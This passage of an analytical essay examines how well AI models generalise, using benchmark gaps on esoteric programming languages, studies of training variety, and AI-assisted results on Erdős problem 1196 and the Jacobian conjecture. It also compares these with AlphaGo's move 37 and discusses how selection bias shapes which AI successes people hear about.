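GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 are within two points of each other on both ordinary benchmarks but 88 points apart on the esoteric languages. Only part of this gap is probably due to a difference in effective robustness, because GPT-5.4 is probably more capable overall than the ordinary benchmarks show. SWE-bench Verified suffers from contamination and faulty tests, and GPT-5.4 leads by 75.1% to 50.8% on a third benchmark, which involves longer work in a command-line terminal. The models also used different harnesses.

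Sharma and colleagues claim only that the esoteric languages are rare and that models differ greatly in how they adapt to them. The researchers can't inspect the training data, so they decline to call the languages formally out-of-distribution.

### Bringing everything into the distribution

Developers might not need models that generalise well. If they train a model on enough kinds of task, users will seldom ask for anything unfamiliar, and the model will appear to handle new problems when it is handling familiar ones. The experiment with Llama 3.1 8B shows how well this can work for a single problem. Steve Newman asks how far this approach can go across everything people want from AI.

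A developer could plausibly train a model on 1,000 separate skills, but could not prepare separate examples for every combination of them. The skills form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and a useful problem may need any of these. A model that often succeeds on such problems must therefore be able to recombine what it has learned, which is already a form of generalisation.

Wide training may also make a model generalise better. New evidence comes from *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, the study in which models failed when symbols swapped their usual roles. Each model saw an example pattern made of arbitrary symbols, then had to complete a new sequence in the same pattern. With words in place of the symbols, a model that saw "cat dog cat" and then "pen cup" should continue with "pen". If the example were "cat dog dog", it should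 continue with "cup".

The researchers tested whether the models had learned the pattern as a rule. They calculated the average difference in internal activity between the two patterns, then added it while a model processed an example, without changing the symbols. If the model switched to the answer for the other pattern, it must have represented the pattern separately from the particular symbols. The researchers call the share of cases in which this happened the flip rate.

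More varied training raised the flip rate from near 0% with 200 different examples to 100% with 100,000. Models with a vocabulary of 100 symbols had a flip rate of 5% if they learned two patterns and 95% if they learned ten. The models' design mattered much less. Even a simple network without attention, the component that language models use to relate words to one another, reached 100%.

When more of the symbols always played the same role in training, the flip rate fell from 98% to almost 0%, while accuracy on new examples of the familiar kind stayed near its maximum. Models can therefore look equally capable on a standard test even though some have learned a rule and others a statistical shortcut. These were small models on artificial tasks, and they reproduced only part of the mechanism that researchers have found in large language models. Still, variety in the training data led these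 models to learn rules, which makes it doubtful that adding tasks to the data is simply an alternative to generalisation.

Developers can also train generalisation more directly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained a model to write a general rule from a few examples before it saw the question. An untrained copy of the model then tried to answer by following the rule, and the first model received a reward when the rule helped. On tasks kept out of training, accuracy rose from 53.3% with ordinary examples to 63.0% with this method.

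The trained model, with 4 billion parameters, wrote more useful rules for these tasks than an untrained model with 32 billion (62% accuracy against 57%). This suggests that practice at finding rules can partly make up for size. It is weaker evidence that the model can handle truly new problems, because the tasks came from a public benchmark that may have been in the original model's training data. The training also helped much more on familiar kinds of task, where accuracy rose from 29.3% to 64.7%.

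### Which failures have shrunk and which persist

Failures have shrunk most on problems that look strange. In the first half of 2026, GPT-5.4 went from solving almost no problems in esoteric programming languages to solving almost all of them, with no change to the model. The leading models' scores on ARC-AGI-3, which uses games with unexplained rules, also rose steeply during the year. In both cases the models could try something, see what happened and correct their mistakes. Weaker models have not caught up. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 5% of the Brainfuck problems, even with unlimited testing.

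Models still struggle with long tasks when they can't use tools. GPT-5.4 failed almost two thirds of the Brainfuck problems when it had to write the programs directly. In practice this is less of a limitation than it was, since models can often use a program to do the repetitive part, but it matters more when assessing what a model can do by itself.

The most persistent failures involve problems that look ordinary. The altered riddles, the question about Alice's brother and the choice between walking and driving to a car wash all closely resemble things people often write about, but the usual answer is wrong. A model that answers a riddle quickly gets no sign of its mistake, whereas a faulty Brainfuck program produces an error or a wrong output. Extended reasoning appears to help, though Nezhurina and colleagues found that it did not remove the fluctuations in the models they tested.

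This pattern makes it hard to judge generalisation from impressions. An observer will be more impressed by a program in a bizarre language than by a correct answer about a car wash, but models have sometimes done worse on the car wash question. Defenders of the reduction can attribute both results to generalisation if they accept that O has at least two parts, one for problems without a familiar pattern and one for problems in which the familiar pattern misleads. They would then have to say which part makes a solution seem clever. Work on unsolved problems is a good place to look for an answer, because it may require a model both to go beyond known methods and to notice when those methods are not working.

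## What the most striking results show

In 2026 AI systems helped settle two mathematical questions that specialists had failed to settle for decades. When judging such a result, it helps to know whether its ingredients were already known, whether anyone had combined them in this way before, how much search and human help it took, and how many attempts failed. A new combination is better evidence of ability than a known one, but it is weaker evidence if an expert supplied the main idea or if the system found it once in ten thousand attempts.

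### Erdős problem 1196

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no number in it divides another. For example, 6, 10 and 15 form a primitive set, but 6, 10 and 30 don't, because 6 divides 30. Erdős measured the size of a primitive set by giving each number a in it the weight

1 / (a log a),

where log is the natural logarithm, and adding up the weights. The weights of 6, 10 and 15 are about 0.093, 0.043 and 0.025, so this set has a total of about 0.161.

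The prime numbers have a total of about 1.64, and the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman proved in 2022 that no primitive set has a larger one. Leaving out small numbers lowers the largest possible total. In 1966 Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that it falls to 1 for sets containing only very large numbers. Mathematicians knew of such sets with totals as close to 1 as one likes, but could not rule out larger totals. The best upper bound, also by Lichtman, was about 1.399.

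In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no formal training in mathematics, gave the problem to OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 Pro. He told Scientific American (*An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*) that he didn't know what the problem was. According to a copy of his prompt that a reader posted in *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, an online discussion started by the user pr337h4m, Price told the model not to search the internet, asked for a full proof or disproof, and warned that the argument might need "non-trivial, creative and novel elements". The model worked for 80 minutes and returned a proof. Price sent it to Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, who saw that it was special and alerted experts.

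### The idea behind the proof

The proof uses chains of divisors. For example, dividing 12 by 3, then by 2, then by 2 again gives the chain 12, 4, 2, 1. Every number in the chain divides all the numbers before it, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them.

Suppose a random procedure generates a chain that includes any given number n with probability 1/(n log n). The total weight of a primitive set is then the sum of the probabilities that the chain includes each member. Because no chain can include two members, this sum is the probability that the chain includes a member of the set, so it can't be more than 1.

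The hard part is finding a procedure with the right probabilities. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) explains that much of the earlier work implicitly relied on chains that always divide by the largest prime factor. These chains favour numbers whose largest prime factor is unusually small, and on their own they give an upper bound of about 1.78 instead of 1. Lichtman needed further ideas to reach 1.399.

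The new proof chooses the divisor at random, with weights from the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool for studying primes. The function gives the weight log p to each prime p and every power of p, and zero to all other numbers. The weights of the divisors of n add up to log n. For 12, the divisors with nonzero weight are 2, 3 and 4, and log 2 + log 3 + log 2 = log 12. Dividing each weight by log 12 turns it into a probability. From 12, the procedure moves to 6 with probability 28%, to 4 with 44% and to 3 with 28%.

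When the procedure is run in reverse, going upwards from 1, it hits each large number n with a probability very close to 1/(n log n). So the total weight of a primitive set of large numbers can't be much more than 1, as Erdős and his colleagues had conjectured.

### How original the proof was

Both ingredients were already known, but the combination was apparently new. Mathematicians had long used random chains to study families of sets in which no set contains another, and the fact that the von Mangoldt weights add up to log n is basic number theory. Alexeev and colleagues, including Price, Lichtman and Tao, write that earlier researchers seem to have overlooked the method since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935.

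Tao told Scientific American that people who had tried the problem "just collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one", and that the problem may have been easier than expected. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) quotes Lichtman's comparison with a chess opening that people had missed because of "human aesthetics and convention". The mathematician Daniel Litt, who had been relatively unimpressed by AI's earlier results, called this one "reasonably interesting". Barreto described the method as a creative step that people had overlooked, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, though he also said he would soon join OpenAI.

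In the mathematicians' discussion, which Bloom hosts under *Erdős Problem #1196*, Tao first suggested that earlier researchers had gone wrong by moving the problem from whole numbers to a continuous setting. Another mathematician objected that Erdős's original argument, and later ones based on it, did not do this. Tao then offered another explanation, that the earlier arguments mainly used a number's size and its largest prime factor, while the new ones use all its prime factors.

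Lichtman replied that he had long wanted to extend the older method from the largest prime factor to the k largest, but that this led to a complicated optimisation problem in k dimensions. He had periodically asked researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind about it, with mixed results. So at least one specialist knew roughly what was missing and had tried to add it step by step. Price's prompt contained no hint of this approach, which may have been an advantage.

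The model's write-up was much less impressive than its idea. Lichtman told Scientific American that the raw proof was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant. He and Tao shortened it. Alexeev and colleagues wrote and checked the published proofs themselves, using the AI's proofs as starting points. They restated the idea in terms of Markov chains, random processes in which the next step depends only on the current state. They then used the idea, with varying amounts of help from AI, to settle several other conjectures and give a shorter proof of Lichtman's 2022 theorem.

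These further uses make the idea look less like an isolated trick, though people did much of the work to develop it. In a blog post also called *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), Tao writes that AI tools made finding and checking the proof extremely fast, but that connecting it with past and future research remained slower work for experts. The person who applied the idea to another Erdős problem could not do so with a single prompt. In a comment on Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #858*, they describe the result as the messy product of exchanges with several copies of the model.

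### Whether the model was lucky

Tao at first suspected that the AI had been somewhat "lucky" to choose the procedure that solved the problem directly. He and others had examined similar procedures, such as one that always divides by a single prime, and the resulting formulas didn't do so. Another mathematician replied that the choice wasn't exactly luck, because the von Mangoldt weights make the calculation independent of how n factorises. But he doubted that AI would always find such things, and thought that luck had probably played some part.

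According to the published summary of its reasoning, the model considered random chains early on, abandoned them, searched for counterexamples and then returned to chains. The summary never mentions the von Mangoldt function, so it doesn't answer Tao's questions about where that idea came from and why the model kept it after dropping so many others. Commenters later asked the model about this, but its answers didn't identify the moment of discovery.

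Tao also warned of "survivor bias". People were running models thousands of times on Erdős problems and reporting almost only the successes, so a fluke could easily be mistaken for insight. He proposed rerunning the model on the same problem without internet access, ideally after announcing the experiment and promising to report any failures.

Arb Research sent Tao ten new runs in which it had asked GPT-5.4 Pro not to search the internet. Eight produced a claimed proof. One of the other two stopped after two minutes, possibly because of a fault. The remaining nine runs took between about 38 and 67 minutes. In almost all of them, the model tried to build a random chain with suitable probabilities, but none used the von Mangoldt procedure. Several reached a sharper version of the result, which people had also derived in the meantime. Tao concluded that there were several natural ways to make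 the problem "actually quite tractable".

This is unusually good evidence that Price didn't receive a proof just by luck, though chance may have determined which proof he received. Tao had read the runs only quickly, so some of the eight proofs may contain errors, and asking a model not to search is a weaker precaution than disconnecting it. But if the model had only a one in a thousand chance of solving the problem in each run, even two successes in ten runs would happen only about once in 22,000 experiments.

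### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 helped refute a conjecture that the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) is easy to undo by subtracting the square of the second number from the first. The map that sends x to x² can't be undone, because 3 and −3 both go to 9.

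The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near a point. If it isn't zero, the map sends different points to different places, as long as they are close enough to that point. According to the Jacobian conjecture, if the determinant of a polynomial map is the same non-zero number everywhere, then no two points go to the same place, however far apart they are. The one-variable case is easy to prove, because the graph of a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line.

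The counterexample has three variables. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same place, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. The third output, for example, is

2x − 3x²y − x³z,

which at the second point is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map with the proof-checking program Isabelle almost immediately. The conjecture is now known to be false for three or more variables, but *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) lists the case of two variables as still open in November.

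Far less is known about this search than about the one for problem 1196. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the map in a short social media post on 19 July. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reported that month that neither his prompts nor the model's output was public. Ramos and colleagues write that the announcement credits the model with "work leading to the map", which could describe anything from a complete discovery to help with calculations.

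Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that Alpöge credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with suggesting the problem. Alpöge has spent a decade using algorithms on problems of this kind, and did not respond to Roytburg's request for comment. It is therefore unclear whether an expert guided the model closely or simply asked it a question, and whether there was one attempt or thousands.

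### Why a blind search would fail

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao counts equations to explain why he doubts that brute force could find the map. The map's polynomials have degree 7, so its determinant could have degree as high as 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all except the constant must be zero, which gives 1,329 equations (the post says 1,299, apparently a slip). A polynomial of degree 7 in three variables has only 120 coefficients, so the three outputs give 360 unknowns. With so many more equations than unknowns, one would not expect a solution. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps to try.

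This is a strong argument against trying coefficients blindly, but a search among maps with a special structure could be far smaller. Mathematicians soon found an explanation that shows one such structure. It starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can come from three such products, because any of its three factors can be the linear polynomial. The multiplication therefore sends three pairs to the same cubic, just as the counterexample sends three points to the same place.

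However, if the linear polynomial's root differs from both roots of the quadratic, a small change to the polynomials moves each root only slightly, so one can still tell which root came from the linear polynomial. Two different pairs that are close together therefore never give the same cubic, although pairs that are far apart can. A counterexample needs this behaviour.

The remaining step is to cut the construction down to three dimensions and check that the result is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows that, apart from symmetries, only three kinds of cut are possible, and one of them works. He calls this a miracle and has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. But once someone has thought of using polynomial multiplication, they only have to check three cases in a search that had looked impossible.

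If Fable 5 thought of that, it was an ingenious step by any ordinary standard. But people worked out this explanation after they had the map, so it does not show how the model or Alpöge found it. Mathew told Roytburg that one can check that the result is correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

Others built on the map within days. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, records that a mathematician named Gallagher produced an infinite family of counterexamples the next day, and that another named Speyer gave a geometric explanation on 23 July. Gao then constructed counterexamples in every dimension above two, and says that the main idea was his own and that Fable 5 assisted with the proofs. Van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, gives a simpler route to a counterexample.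 The speed of this work suggests that the mathematics was within people's reach, though knowing that the conjecture was false and having an example to study must have helped a great deal.

### Beyond human precedent

AlphaGo's most famous move shows that a system can surprise experts without any broad knowledge. In 2016 DeepMind's program played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. On move 37 of the second game it made a shoulder hit, placing a stone diagonally next to an opponent's stone. *AI Finds A Way* quotes David Silver of DeepMind, who was there, as saying that players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Some thought the operator had made a mistake. The stone turned out to be important in the middle of the board, and AlphaGo won.

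The shoulder hit was an old move, but nobody expected it there. AlphaGo had improved by playing against itself, which Silver describes as millions of "micro discoveries" piled on top of one another. The program tries a variation, keeps it if it works, and builds on it, unlike the robots in Tao's picture, which can jump but cannot climb. Many attempts failed in practice games that the audience never saw.

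A later version, AlphaGo Zero, provides better evidence than a single move. Over 40 days of playing against itself, it found the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years. It then replaced some of them with its own, which leading players now study. In poker, the program Libratus similarly beat champions in 2017 with unusually large bets that top players did not then use.

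*AI Finds A Way* treats such cases as evidence that a trained model can do more than fill in the gaps between its training examples. They do show that a system trained on rewards can go beyond anything people have done. But AlphaGo's practice games were part of its training distribution too. After so many practice games, a position that called for a shoulder hit on the fifth line may have been quite ordinary for AlphaGo. Spectators compared the move with the human games they knew, so it could seem new to them without being outside AlphaGo's training distribution.

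The same work mentions search algorithms that proposed quantum optics experiments, which researchers at first dismissed as impossible but later validated. Here too, experts needed a reliable way to separate good proposals from bad ones. Laboratory tests serve roughly the same purpose for experiments as the final score does in Go.

### Which successes people hear about

| Case | Old ingredients | New combination | Search and human help | Failed attempts |
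|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 1196 | yes | apparently | one prompt, 80 minutes; experts rewrote the proof | 2 of 10 reruns |
| Jacobian counterexample | probably | yes | an expert worked with the model; details not public | unknown |
| Move 37 | yes | yes, to human players | extensive play against itself | very many in practice games |

All three are famous because they succeeded. *AI Finds A Way* contains 26 anecdotes chosen because they surprised researchers, so it can't show how often systems try something unusual and fail. Choosing the problems before anyone knows the results gives a fairer estimate of the success rate. In Epoch AI's fixed-budget test on 68 open Erdős problems, GPT-6 Astra solved 2, or about 3%. With so few successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 10%. People had already run earlier models on many Erdős problems, so some of the easier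 ones had probably been solved before the test.

As with the question about Alice's brother, the average success rate does not show how reliable the successes are. If a model has a 3% chance on every problem, someone who reruns a reported success will see it again about 3% of the time. If the model always solves a few problems and never solves the rest, the reruns will succeed, as most apparently did for problem 1196. That solution was not a lucky attempt, but people heard about it because the problem was one of the few that suited the model. Success on it is therefore weak evidence about how the model would do on another open problem.

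AI systems' successes may have looked more ingenious on average because the systems could only write short proofs. Castelvecchi reported in May that their limit was three or four pages. When a problem that has resisted experts for decades has a proof that short, finding it usually took a surprising idea, whereas 150 pages of careful technical work seldom strike people as a clever trick.

Even when questions are set in advance, a success rate is only as reliable as the checking of the answers. For First Proof, a trial in February, specialists supplied questions from unpublished work, so that only they knew the answers, and anyone could submit solutions written by AI. By May it was still unclear whether some of the solutions were correct, because nearly all were in ordinary mathematical prose and only one had passed a check in Lean.

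### How the four views explain these cases

Problem 1196 gives some support to the view that apparent cleverness is misleading. Observers thought the problem harder than it was, and the reruns made the solution look less miraculous. But the case contradicts the strongest version of that view, which is that the impression comes more from observers' ignorance than from the system's abilities. The experts still regarded the method as new and useful after searching the literature, reading the summary of the model's reasoning and seeing the reruns. No earlier proof existed for the model to copy, and luck does not explain the reruns.

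Someone who thinks cleverness is broad capability can explain the solution to problem 1196 quite naturally. GPT-5.4 Pro had extensive knowledge of both number theory and combinatorics, and it did not habitually start with the largest prime factor. Most reruns also succeeded, which fits this explanation well, since a strong solver should usually succeed on a problem that is easy for it. If the solution had required a rare flash of inspiration, most reruns should have failed.

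But AlphaGo shows that a system can seem clever without broad capability. It could play only Go, so its average score over many kinds of task would have been close to zero, about the same as that of a program that does only long division. Neither could handle a new kind of problem, yet only AlphaGo produced something that experts called creative. If general capability (G) has to be a single average over many tasks, this pair is a good counterexample to the claim that apparent cleverness is just broad capability and generalisation.

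A defender can again score capability separately in each field and point out that AlphaGo was far more capable than the division program at Go, a game in which strong play often requires unexpected moves. This is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that broad capability explains cleverness. The defender now claims that a system seems clever when it is very good at something people find hard, even if it can do nothing else.

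These results may have required only modest generalisation. The model probably had to generalise to some extent to apply a method from combinatorics to a question about primitive sets, since nobody had publicly done so before. But both subjects were surely in its training data, and most reruns found the connection, so the step may not have been very large. Move 37 may have needed little more than local generalisation from AlphaGo's practice games. The strict form of the generalisation view holds that a solution is clever only if the problem was new to the system. This is hard to reconcile with the reaction to move 37, unless players would withdraw their praise on learning about the practice games. Silver, who knew exactly how AlphaGo had trained, still called the move creative.

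All of these cases can be explained without a further property of cleverness, but they don't rule one out. In problem 1196, the best place to look for it would be the moment when the model chose the von Mangoldt weights, but the published summary doesn't describe that moment. The choice of weights also matters less because other runs apparently solved the problem without featuring them. For the Jacobian conjecture, the only certainty is that nobody copied the answer from an earlier proof. Insight, a well-designed search, a very large number of attempts and expert guidance could each have contributed. Repeated runs from the same starting prompt, with every failure reported, would show which of these mattered most.
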